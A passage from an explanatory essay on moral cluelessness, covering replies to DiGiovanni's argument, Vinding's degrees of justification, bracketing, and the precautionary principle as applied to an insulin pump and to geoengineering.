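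Another reply is that people have to choose something anyway. He answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option is better. That is true, but a person might still make a best guess. Greaves considers the view that rational people in such cases settle on a credence and act on it, and thinks it may be correct. DiGiovanni objects that any particular number is arbitrary. Much of the dispute depends on whether a weakly supported guess is better than none.

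In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, held a competition for replies to his argument. *Results* (Aldred, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges did not significantly change their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

The winning essay argues that even a clueless person can rule some acts out. Suppose she has no idea whether some claim is true. One act would help ten people if it is true, another would help ten if it is false, and a third would help one person either way. Neither of the first two is better than the third at every credence, but tossing a coin to choose between them is, because it helps five people on average however likely the claim is to be true. So she has a reason not to choose the third. The essay suggests choosing an act that is uniquely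 best at one or more reasonable credences. One judge replied that such an act might look terrible at another, which makes this a weak reason for choosing it.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to treating comparisons as all or nothing. Suppose an act's value compared with doing nothing could be anywhere from −1 to 99. Under the maximality rule, nobody can say that the act is better, and the same would be true if the range were −50 to 50. When the alternative is worth exactly 0, one of Vinding's suggested measures divides the midpoint of the range by half its width, which gives 0.98 for the first range and 0 for the second. This is a sensible way to separate a nearly clear case from a hopeless one, but it requires people to know roughly where their ranges end, and a judge doubted that they do.

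Others propose "bracketing", setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. A donor could then buy bednets because they protect children now. But the conclusion can depend on how she groups the effects. If she considers each person separately, for example, the nets may seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so she again can't tell whether to buy them.

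### Precaution and the effects of doing nothing

People who worry about unknown effects often appeal to the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would forbid a new technology until its makers have shown it is safe.

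The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, because doing nothing has risks too. If the company withholds its pump, patients will keep injecting insulin and sometimes get the dose wrong. If governments had banned chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, families would have kept refrigerators that could poison them.

The minister who rejected geoengineering counted doing nothing as worth 0 in every case, but letting the climate warm may also lead to outcomes nobody has listed. Suppose she thinks those outcomes would average −60. She should then reject geoengineering only if she expects its unlisted outcomes to average worse than −150.

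A defender of precaution can reply that familiar options usually have fewer unknown dangers. Doctors have used insulin injections for about a century, so they have probably discovered most of the serious dangers, while a new pump has no such track record. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for the pump than for the syringe. The argument helps the minister less, because a rapidly warming world is also unfamiliar.

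She might instead consider which course would be easier to abandon, but that depends on the scale. The particles from a small trial would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. If the world relied on such particles for decades while greenhouse gases kept building up, stopping suddenly would bring back much of the suppressed warming within a decade or two.
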